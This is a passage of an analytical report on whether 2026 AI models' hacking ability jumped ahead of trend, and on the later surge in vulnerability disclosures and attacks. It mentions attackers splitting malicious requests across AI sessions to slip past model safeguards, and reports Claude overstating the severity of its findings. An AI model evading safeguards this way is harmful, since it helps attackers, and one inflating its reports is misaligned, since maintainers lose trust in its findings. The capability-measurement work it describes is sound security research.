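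Open-weight models are also often cheaper. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus and estimated $6.12 for GLM. The same budget would therefore cover about two and a half GLM attempts for each Opus attempt. On tasks where repeated attempts help, the effective delay may be shorter than the one in the table.

### The missing experiment

Each of these studies leaves something uncontrolled. Forescout compared models, nearly all from about the same time, on one target with only five runs each. Provos kept his harness the same but used different models on different projects. Fort kept the code the same but removed the search.

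A better experiment would have Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models of late 2026 and an open-weight model search fixed versions of perhaps twenty real projects for vulnerabilities. Each model would use both Carlini's simple loop and an elaborate harness like Provos's, because a harness written for an old model can hold back a new one. The experiment would also set several budgets in dollars, so that a cheaper model could make more attempts.

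The agents would have to report every suspicion, including those they would normally discard. Someone would then put all the reports in the same format, shuffle them and give them to reviewers who do not know which model wrote which. Otherwise, a reviewer who expects more from Mythos Preview might work harder to confirm its findings. The final comparison would be the number of distinct confirmed vulnerabilities per dollar, including the cost of the reviewers' time.

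The results for Opus 4.6 at the largest budgets would help indicate whether it had a small chance of finding the flaws that Mythos Preview found, or almost none. If the models' ranking changes with the harness, it makes little sense to discuss a model's ability to find vulnerabilities without saying how it was run.

At $10,000 for each combination of project, model and harness, the searches would cost $1.6 million, less than 2 percent of what Anthropic offered through Glasswing. The reviewers might well cost more. The experiment will become harder to run as companies withdraw their old closed models, although anyone with a copy of GLM-5.2 can keep using it.

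## Whether AI capability jumped ahead of its trend

Nobody has run the experiment that would separate the model's effect from those of its tools and budget, but published test scores allow a cruder check. Mythos Preview's scores should lie well above the trend in earlier models' scores if it was a step change, and close to that trend if it was one more increment.

### Months ahead of schedule

To measure a jump, researchers put many test results on one scale, plot the best model at each date and fit a line. The line predicts a score for the day a new model comes out, and the model's distance above it gives the size of the jump:

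months ahead = 12 × (model's score − trend score on its release date) / (points gained per year)

Epoch AI's general index covers many kinds of skill, and the best models gain about 14 points a year on it. GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, scored 161.7 when the trend line was at 160.1, which put it a little over a month ahead. The 90 percent interval for its score is 159.0 to 164.9, so it could have been anywhere from a month behind the trend to four months ahead.

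As with AISI's two doubling times, whether a model looks ahead of trend depends heavily on the choice of trend line. The best models gained only about 6 points a year on this index until September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5.5 Pro was about three years ahead of where that older trend would have led, but close to the steeper trend since then.

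### Epoch AI's cyber index

In June 2026, Epoch AI applied a version of this method to about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Scores had followed a straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of it, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Both models were ahead of the trend even at the low end of their intervals, but how far ahead is much less certain.

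The index mostly measures how well models build exploits, and only one of its benchmarks is explicitly about defence. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and a set of 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The seven-month lead therefore doesn't show whether the model was also ahead of trend at finding flaws.

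No public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities could still distinguish between the best models. The nearest substitute was an internal Anthropic test, in which Mythos 5 triggered a crash 80 percent of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7 percent and Opus 4.8 61.5 percent. The three models came out within about two months of each other, too short a period to establish a trend.

Epoch AI also gives two reasons why some people saw no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. First, many of the early tests comparing them had the same ceiling problem as CyberGym. Second, some published scores came from an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a copy saved during development), which was very close to GPT-5.5. Some sceptics were therefore right about the version they had scores for, but the version that Glasswing participants received in April was much stronger.

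Scores on the newer tests also need adjusting. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70 percent of its flaws can be exploited in the way the test requires, so Epoch AI capped the maximum score at 65 percent and treated that as full marks. Epoch AI found similar results with any cap of 50 percent or higher.

### Simulated intrusions

AISI tests models on short hacking challenges and on attacks against whole networks. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time.

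Each of those challenges tests one particular skill. The Last Ones, a simulated company network, requires 32 steps in sequence, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that these steps would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, the next best, completed 16.

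These results came from one checkpoint. A newer one that AISI tested finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and did not finish Cooling Tower in any.

Both networks were easier to attack than a well-run company's. The model started with network access, nobody was defending the networks, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but drew no conclusion about well-defended ones.

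Importantly, a second company got close within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. But GPT-5.5 Pro was only about a month ahead of trend on Epoch AI's general index, which has no score for Mythos Preview. The jump on hacking tests was larger, possibly because small improvements compound over the many steps of a long attack.

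### How steady gains produce sudden success

Success rates multiply over the steps of an attack or the stages of an exploit. A model that succeeds 80 percent of the time at each of ten steps completes the attack about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). If its success rate per step rises to 95 percent, it completes the attack about 60 percent of the time. Someone who sees only whole attacks would see the model go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding.

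The argument is correct, but its usual presentation understates the underlying gain. Raising the success rate from 80 to 95 percent cuts the failure rate from 20 percent to 5, a fourfold improvement. The table shows what happens if the failure rate keeps halving.

| Failure rate per step | Success on a 10-step attack | Success on a 100-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | almost 0 |
| 10% | 35% | almost 0 |
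| 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 1.25% | 88% | 28% |
| 0.625% | 94% | 53% |

On the hundred-step attack, a model could halve its failure rate per step twice without noticeably raising its chance of completing the attack. Two later halvings would raise that chance from 8 to 53 percent.

If an agent is equally likely to fail at any point in its work, halving its failure rate doubles the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability. At AISI's February rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, the two halvings that raise the ten-step attack's success rate from 11 to 60 percent would take roughly nine months. That is little time for a hospital to replace equipment, but the rise would not be sudden.

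The Last Ones allows a rough check. If its 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would mean a success rate of about 95 percent per step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 would mean just under 98 percent. At those rates, Opus 4.6 should have finished roughly two attempts in ten and Mythos Preview between four and five, but they finished none and three. The steps are clearly not equally hard, and the later ones probably stopped both models more often than this calculation assumes.

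Thresholds also cannot explain the whole jump in Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI gave partial credit on ExploitBench and AISI's networks for the share of stages or steps a model completed, which should smooth out the effect of all-or-nothing scoring. Mythos Preview still made big jumps on both.

### The length of feasible tasks

AISI's doubling time comes from a method that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, developed for software tasks. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* sets out the formula behind it:

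chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *β*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *β* is the difficulty of the task, and *a* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. METR proposed measuring difficulty by the time a person needs to complete the task. Researchers test a model on tasks of many lengths, fit the curve and read off the length at which the model succeeds, say, 80 percent of the time. AISI estimated that length at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers then plot the length for successive models and calculate how fast it doubles.

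| Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking (Lyptus Research) | since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Hacking (Lyptus Research) | since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | estimate of November 2025 | 8 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months |
| Software (METR) | 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months |
| Software (METR's data, AISI's calculation) | since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

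The Lyptus figures come from The Decoder, and METR's seven-month figure comes from METR (2026). All three groups find a faster rate for the more recent period, so progress had apparently sped up before Mythos Preview existed. This supports the view that a steep trend was already under way, but not the expectation that the old, slower rate would continue.

AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the 4.7-month trend. It could not tell whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. It also could not measure the size of the break very well, because finding the task length at which a model starts to fail requires tasks that the model fails. Only six of AISI's tasks would take a person eight hours or more, the longest would take twelve, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

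AISI deliberately made the test harder by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a length. On its simulated networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought models would probably have done better with more. The 4.7-month figure therefore measures improvement under a tight token limit, and a well-funded attacker would get more out of the models.

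The human completion times behind these measurements are uncertain too. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. METR had timings for only five of its 31 software tasks of eight hours or longer, and it warns that the choice of tasks affects the trend. AISI's result did not depend on any single model, though. When it left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

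A more basic objection is that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, the forecast task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI found and 41 times what Google found. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. These were research tasks, which seldom have a test as clear as whether an exploit works, so the gap may be smaller for hacking. Still, it is a good reason to use task lengths to compare models rather than to judge what an agent can do unaided in a real network.

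### A single jump or a steeper line

A model seven months ahead of the trend on 7 April had the score that the trend would reach in early November. If Mythos Preview was a one-off, the best models should have improved little over the summer while the trend caught up.

Models kept improving. Mythos 5 was modestly better in June, and by September GPT-6 Astra was far better at building exploits. Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a long attack from beginning to end. Its scores can be used as a rough series, since Irregular told Epoch AI that scores from different companies are comparable.

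| Model | Released | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 0% |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 29% |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 17% |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 59% |

The best score in the table rose by 29 points in the five months to April and by another 30 in the next five, which looks more like a steeper trend than a single jump. The evidence is limited, because the benchmark has only ten scenarios and a model that makes progress without finishing any of them still scores zero. Some major releases, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also stayed below Mythos Preview for months.

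Astra may have been a separate jump. Working with OpenAI, Irregular gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Some of the challenges require finding a new vulnerability, which makes the result some of the better evidence that discovery improved along with exploitation. Neither model solved any challenge in the "Elite" group, and each succeeded only about half the time in a separate set of tasks on evading detection.

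AISI found an even sharper contrast between models on a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 11 and 12 completed runs, respectively. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

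When a test's results go from all failures to all successes, they can't show how large the underlying improvement was. For the newest models, run times and costs are more informative. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. According to AISI, the models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before on its simulated networks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public versions would not behave this way.

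Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the test's design, stated its conclusion in the title of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). AISI called Mythos Preview "a step up" in April, but by July it was describing that model and GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing.

AI doing AI research would be a plausible cause of a steeper trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November study of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The estimate covers general ability rather than vulnerability research, and Anthropic let METR publish almost none of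 the data.

Public models showed nothing similar on Epoch AI's general index over the summer. By mid-August none had beaten the score Claude Fable 5 set in June, which left the best of them almost two months behind the trend line. Anthropic's internal models may have been improving faster than the public ones, or the discrepancy may come from differences between the two measures.

The forum user dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's chart without its trend lines to see what else would fit. METR had argued against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fit the data quite well. He had to guess which of the unnamed models was Mythos, so this shows only that several trends can fit a few points. A jump followed by a steeper slope seems a reasonable description of the hacking results too.

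Mowshowitz instead attributes the jump to Mythos Preview's size, and argues that the model fits the trend once size is counted. Larger models are generally more capable, so a company that builds an unusually large one can get ahead of the trend over time while staying on the trend for models of that size. If he is right, building Mythos Preview required no new discovery, and other companies could match it by paying for equally large models. For banks, though, the model still arrived months early, because they have to cope with whatever exists at the time.

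### How rare large jumps have been

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), an AI Impacts study of past technologies, counts a jump as "moderate" if it is worth at least ten years of earlier progress and "large" if it is worth at least a hundred. It found ten clearly large jumps in a search of 37 trends.

Even that probably overstates how common large jumps are. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges that its cases are heavily skewed towards them because its researchers went looking for them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a broader list of 50 technologies. It finds a big jump in 12 and guesses that about four would count as large and clear after a closer look, though it says even four may be too many. Four is 8 percent of the technologies over their whole history, so a forecast that a particular technology will jump within the next few months should start from a much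 lower figure.

Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, far short of even a moderate jump by the best-known historical standard. A gradualist can fairly say that nothing discontinuous happened by that standard.

However, the standard suits slow technologies better than fast ones. If the length of feasible hacking tasks doubles every 4.7 months, ten years of progress is more than 25 doublings. To count as a moderate jump, a new model would have to handle tasks nearly 50 million times as long as its predecessor's. No model could do that, and one that fell far short could still overwhelm every defence in use. In seven months at the same rate, the length of feasible tasks would double about one and a half times, making them almost three times as long.

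Defenders will find it more useful to compare the jump with the time they need to react. Seven months is more than twice the 90 days that software makers usually get to fix a flaw, so anyone who had planned their defences around the earlier trend lost enough time for two full rounds of fixes.

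## Disclosures and attacks since the forecast

By early December 2026, eight months after Ptacek's essay, the number of published vulnerabilities had clearly risen above its earlier trend. Attacks had also increased, but estimates of the increase vary depending on who is counting and what they count.

### Over 100,000 CVEs

The public catalogue gained 48,150 CVEs in 2025, according to a tracking site that Cornelißen (2026) cites in *100.000 CVEs*. By 14 November 2026, the same site had counted 97,664 for that year. A separate count by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, had passed 100,000 on 13 November. Both counts were more than double the 2025 total, with almost seven weeks of the year left.

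Submissions to the US vulnerability database had already risen 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, or about 29 percent a year. In the first three months of 2026 they were a third higher than a year earlier, close to that trend. The figures come from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, as reported in *Google*, an article for the news site The Record (Greig, 2026).

Disclosures broke from their earlier trend in the months after Ptacek's forecast. Greig reports that Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) puts them at 5,045 in January and 10,740 in August. The rate then rose again. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, had counted 57,883 CVEs by the end of August, and its mid-November total implies more than 16,000 a month in the autumn, about four times the monthly average for 2025.

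FIRST, an international association of security teams, forecast 66,000 CVEs for 2026, according to *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*, a blog post by the software vendor DefectDojo. The forecast was 37 percent above the 2025 total, but the 2026 count passed it in September. Greig reports that experts were by then projecting 96,000 for the year, and the count passed that figure in mid-November. If the autumn rate continues, 2026 will end with about 125,000 CVEs, nearly twice FIRST's forecast.

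Before June, Microsoft's monthly updates fixed about 100 vulnerabilities on average, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), a post for Talos, Cisco's security research group. The July update fixed 622 and the October update fixed 1,415.

### What inflates the counts

Part of the growth comes from changes in registration. Zero Day Clock notes that more organisations can now issue CVE identifiers, so more of the flaws people find are catalogued. But this expansion has been going on for years, so it can hardly explain a doubling between January and August.

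Minor bugs are another possible cause. In the podcast episode *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, Wilson (2026) argues that the number of fixes in an update is a misleading measure because some bugs are much easier to exploit than others. Projects like curl also struggle to keep trivial flaws out of the catalogue.

Google's figures suggest that serious flaws increased as well. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that high-risk disclosures rose 167 percent, from 131 in January to 350 in August, while disclosures as a whole rose 113 percent. Google rates a flaw high-risk if attackers could use it to do direct damage without overcoming any major obstacle. Because Google assigns the rating, people who exaggerate the flaws they report should not affect it much. High-risk flaws were still only about 3 percent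 of the total.

Monthly figures can also jump when one company publishes a large batch. Greig reports that many of the year's disclosures came from a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink.

Several reports of the same flaw should produce only one CVE, so duplicates mostly inflate other totals, such as a company's tally of the flaws its AI has found.

### Why only 442 CVEs name Anthropic

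In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the company credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5 percent of the year's total. In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) had reported that Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws, almost 300 for every credited CVE. (Anthropic's staff had put the participants' total at more than 10,000 in September, so the two totals probably count different things.)

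Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco search their own software, and that what they fix there does not appear in Anthropic's public record. VulnCheck's count therefore probably misses much of the rise in serious CVEs that Epoch AI found at 21 organisations.

Anthropic does publish figures for the open-source software it searches itself. Most of the findings had not got very far by 2 November:

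| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Some projects asked for unchecked reports, so a finding can be reported to them without first being confirmed. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" for other findings, and it has confirmed some flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

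VulnCheck calls the project a "staggering failure", citing 217 fixes and 1,654 duplicates. Cornelißen replies that 217 is only the number of findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, and that maintainers have released fixes for 629. That is still only one in eight of the findings Anthropic reported. He agrees with VulnCheck that the model exaggerates the severity of its findings, citing an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings critical or high and maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Both critics have something to sell or promote. Cornelißen, for example, runs a smaller AI search of his own.

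The 442 CVEs are a poor guide to how much of the surge is due to AI, because many other people were searching with AI tools. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-driven search accounts for "a majority of what we're seeing", though this is his expert judgment rather than a count. VulnCheck could tie only 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI in the first half of the year.

### How many flaws attackers used

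Google found 141 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. Greig quotes Google as attributing the rise to attackers' rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

Zero-days also increased, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11, according to Woollacott, who calls the increase marginal. That seems to understate it. At the 2025 rate, eight months would bring about 64 zero-days, and chance alone would seldom move that total by more than 16. At 11 a month the total is 88, which is 24 higher. If the rate holds, the year will end with about 130, clearly above the earlier range of 60 to 100 but well short of the 200 that would strongly suggest a step change.

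By the same rounded figures, n-days rose from two or three a month to about seven. They grew much faster than zero-days but accounted for only just over half of the total increase.

CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, a Talos newsletter, Rosendahl (2026) reports that CISA added 37 percent more flaws to the list than a year earlier, while the number of new CVEs rose 105 percent. Additions had risen 30 percent the year before, so the 37 percent increase looks a lot like gradual change.

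VulnCheck keeps a longer list of its own, and finds that attackers exploit a stable share of about 1.4 percent of all vulnerabilities. The organisations count different things:

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Flaws disclosed and exploited within the period | 141 in January to August, up two-thirds per month |
| Google, zero-days only | Flaws exploited before a patch existed | About 11 a month, up from 8 |
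| CISA | Flaws of any age, added to its list on evidence of exploitation | Additions up 37 percent in a year |
| VulnCheck | The same, from a wider range of evidence | 1,363 by mid-November, about 1.4 percent of CVEs |

Google's large increase and VulnCheck's stable share are compatible. If the number of CVEs doubles and attackers still exploit 1.4 percent of them, they are exploiting twice as many flaws. Google's total is also smaller than VulnCheck's because it leaves out old flaws that attackers use for the first time, and Google Threat Intelligence Group relies on its own investigations and outside reports it trusts.

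VulnCheck's totals point to a sharper rise late in the year. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that the company counted 495 exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, or about 83 a month. To reach 1,363 by mid-November, VulnCheck must have added about 190 a month after that. This comparison assumes that the company counted the same way throughout. It also dates each entry by when it learned of an attack, which may be long after the attack happened. Still, these figures would make it hard to defend CyberScoop's summer headline that the threat level "has not changed".

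### Are flaws found by AI more dangerous?

Attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck tied to AI in the first half of the year. That share, 1.3 percent, roughly matches the rate for all vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

With only 14 cases, the true rate could be from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent. VulnCheck's count is therefore too small to rule out that attackers are half as likely, or 1.5 times as likely, to exploit a flaw that AI found as they are to exploit other flaws. CyberScoop adds that the big search programmes ran for only part of the period. Glasswing started in April, and its rivals at Microsoft and OpenAI started in May.

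VulnCheck's comparison also doesn't show how many flaws attackers found with AI, though it is good evidence that defenders' AI-assisted discoveries were no more dangerous than other people's. A CVE usually names an AI tool because a defender used it and wanted the credit. If a criminal finds a flaw with an agent, the eventual CVE will probably credit whoever investigated the attack.

### From patch to exploit

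A patch can show attackers the flaw it fixes. Suppose the maker of the thumbnail program releases a new version that changes only the size calculation for one rare format. Anyone who compares the two versions can see where the flaw was, and every customer who has not updated is still vulnerable. The technique is old, but it used to take a skilled person, especially when the source code was secret. An agent can now do much of the reading, as it did in the experiment that turned Mozilla's public fixes into attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each.

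Google's researchers consider it "possible" that this takes attackers fewer resources than searching for zero-days, which would explain why n-days grew faster. They infer this possibility from the pattern of attacks and do not claim to have seen it happen in most cases.

Their main example is a flaw in BeyondTrust software that an autonomous AI agent from Hacktron AI, working on the defenders' side, found early in the year. The public disclosure gave attackers the information they needed. Google saw one group exploiting the flaw within four days of the disclosure, and five more within a week. The attackers stole data and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency.

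Open-source projects have an additional problem because their developers often discuss and fix flaws in public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that agents can turn clues from these discussions and fixes into working exploits. Projects usually keep a serious flaw secret until users can install the fix, but if the fix appears in the public code a week earlier, an attacker with an agent has that week to develop an exploit before users can update.

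Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that some researchers now publish flaws at once instead of giving software makers the customary 90 days, on the grounds that if one AI can find a flaw, any AI can. That is a reasonable worry about easy flaws. But immediately publishing a flaw that takes thousands of runs to find could give it to attackers months before they would otherwise have had it.

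Published exploit code speeds up attacks even more. According to Cornelißen, the security company CrowdStrike found that 88 percent of attacks that used a public proof of concept began within 48 hours of its publication. More of this material is available than before, though much of it is useless. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, writes that VulnCheck had reviewed over 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August, equal to 87 percent of its total for all of 2025. AI-written fakes have become common for well-known flaws, and rejected entries are usually rejected because they contain no exploit.

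The figures on speed are less consistent than the headlines suggest:

- VulnCheck's median time from a CVE's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.
- The number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication stayed at roughly 200.
- The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 percent.
- Rapid7, another security company, found an average of three days for serious flaws in the third quarter, with 71 percent of exploitation in the first week, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*.

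The first three figures come from the same company. Across them, the slower attacks seem to have become faster, while the number of very fast ones hardly changed. Rapid7's figure of three days is far below VulnCheck's 80 mainly because the two companies tracked different flaws. Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited flaws rated high or critical, 34 of which required neither a password nor any action by a user. VulnCheck's list includes flaws in obscure products, which attackers may not target for months.

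### Attackers' exploits and attackers' agents

In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. According to CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*, the exploit got past two-factor authentication in a popular open-source, web-based tool for administering systems. A well-known criminal group planned to use it against many victims at once. Google warned the tool's developers, who fixed the flaw. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says this "may have prevented" the attack.

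Google's evidence was in the code, which contained tutorial-like explanations of the sort models write and a made-up severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the exploit, but Google could not tell whether a model had also found the flaw. It was confident that the criminals had used neither its own Gemini nor Mythos. If that is right, a model outside the restricted programme was good enough to write the exploit, at least for a flaw that did not require getting past a browser's layers of defence.

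John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, called the case "probably the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, since a careful criminal would delete the explanations, making the exploit look like any other. But one confirmed case is little evidence of how many others there were.

Attackers can also use agents without doing any vulnerability research. Once they have stolen a password or found an unpatched server, they still have to explore the network, decide what to steal and avoid detection. An agent that helps with those tasks makes break-ins easier, even if every flaw involved is years old.

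Rapid7 found that attackers used AI in their operations in 8 percent of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter. In the documented cases, people still chose the targets and aims, while AI helped carry out the attacks and make tactical decisions. Some attackers split a malicious task across several AI sessions so that no single request would trigger a model's safeguards. Christiaan Beek, who leads Rapid7's intelligence work, complained that company boards confuse the explosion in vulnerability discovery with exploitation, "which hasn't materialized".

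The 8 percent figure is only rough. Investigators can usually tell which flaw an attacker used, but seldom whether an agent ran the commands, so some cases will be missing. Security firms also have a reason to write up attacks that involve AI, because those attract attention, and that could raise the share.

### PHP, Java and the autumn warnings

In October, serious flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, set off what CNBC called a global scramble. Quintin (2026) writes in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that a large share of the web went down that week. Some commentators called the month "Black October". PHP runs nearly 70 percent of websites, and a small number of volunteers maintain it in their free time.

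A website can go down because somebody attacked it or because its owner took it offline to install a fix, so the outages are poor evidence of how many sites attackers broke into. They do show how much disruption a flaw can cause when most of the web shares the same code.

A big flaw in Java followed in mid-November. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) quotes The New York Times as saying that government agencies and about 90 percent of the largest US companies use Java. Around the same time, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency. The Wall Street Journal linked them to hurried patching. Bank of America had already brought in 1,000 contractors to fix the flaws that Mythos found.

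If the Journal is right, faster discovery can cause harm without any attacker. An organisation that used to test an update for two weeks now has to choose between installing it untested and staying exposed while agents study the patch. In his essay, Ptacek worried about equipment that nobody can patch quickly, but these outages happened at organisations with plenty of staff and money.

The official warnings in late autumn were mostly about AI-aided intrusion. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but otherwise not new, and said that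 good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, which is roughly eight times the daily rate. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, but the number of reports can also rise because companies look harder or because one flaw affects many companies.

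On 5 December the FBI also warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026).

These reports are evidence of a sudden increase in attacks, which is part of what Ptacek feared, but much weaker evidence for his claim about vulnerability research. If good practice stops nearly all the attacks, most of them probably did not depend on a zero-day.

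### Routers, printers and fridges

Ptacek also predicted that attackers would turn to neglected systems such as routers and printers, but the lists of exploited flaws do not show that yet.

In VulnCheck's data for the first half of the year, website management software accounted for 163 of the 495 exploited flaws, or a third. Network edge devices, which connect an organisation to the internet, came next with 68. Operating systems had 44 and server software 40. AI products, a new kind of target, made up almost 6 percent. Google puts the share for edge and security devices at 14 percent, about the same as VulnCheck's figure. Rosendahl reports that networking equipment's share of CISA's additions rose slightly, to 27 percent.

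Attackers were already going after most of these targets. Anyone on the internet can reach edge devices, and Google says that attackers "continue" to focus on them. The prominence of website software may fit the prediction a little better, since many websites run small add-ons that one person maintains, but those were also popular targets long before coding agents.

Researchers seem to have turned to neglected devices sooner than attackers did. Totolink is the kind of manufacturer Ptacek had in mind, and its routers were among the year's largest sources of disclosures. Those flaws are now public, and owners of cheap routers rarely install updates.

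One October incident looks more like what he described. Attackers in France heated supermarket fridges to 50°C, according to a news item in Rosendahl's newsletter. Few people think of a fridge as a computer, but the attackers could have done this with a stolen password instead of a new flaw.

Some attacks on neglected devices may also have gone unnoticed. Large companies pay for software that monitors their servers, but hardly anyone does the same for printers. A list of known exploited flaws will always be most complete for the products that security firms monitor.

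### Why exploitation has grown more slowly than discovery

One explanation is that defenders found the flaws before attackers did. In the first half of the year, most of the prominent search programmes belonged to software makers and their partners, who could fix flaws before announcing them. When Microsoft released its September update, attackers had exploited only three of the 975 flaws it covered. For October's update, the figure was one of 1,415. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck concluded that frontier models were so far "more likely to give cyber defenders an advantage".

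Dontje expects the surge to level off once agents have worked through the backlog of old code. Talos bases this partly on format string flaws, a bug class that researchers first recognised in 2000, where discoveries rose until 2005 and then declined. The comparison is encouraging for the long run, but it covers only one class of flaw, and five years of rising discoveries would be hard on the people who install the patches.

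Attackers may also have little use for more flaws. Hinton points out that they need only enough working exploits to reach their targets, and can use the same one against many organisations. If a criminal group can handle ten break-ins a week and already has three reliable exploits, another hundred would not let it carry out more break-ins, but it could do so if each one took less work. Attacks could therefore rise steeply while the lists of exploited flaws, which count each flaw once, rise slowly. The Japanese figures and CISA's list together show roughly this pattern.

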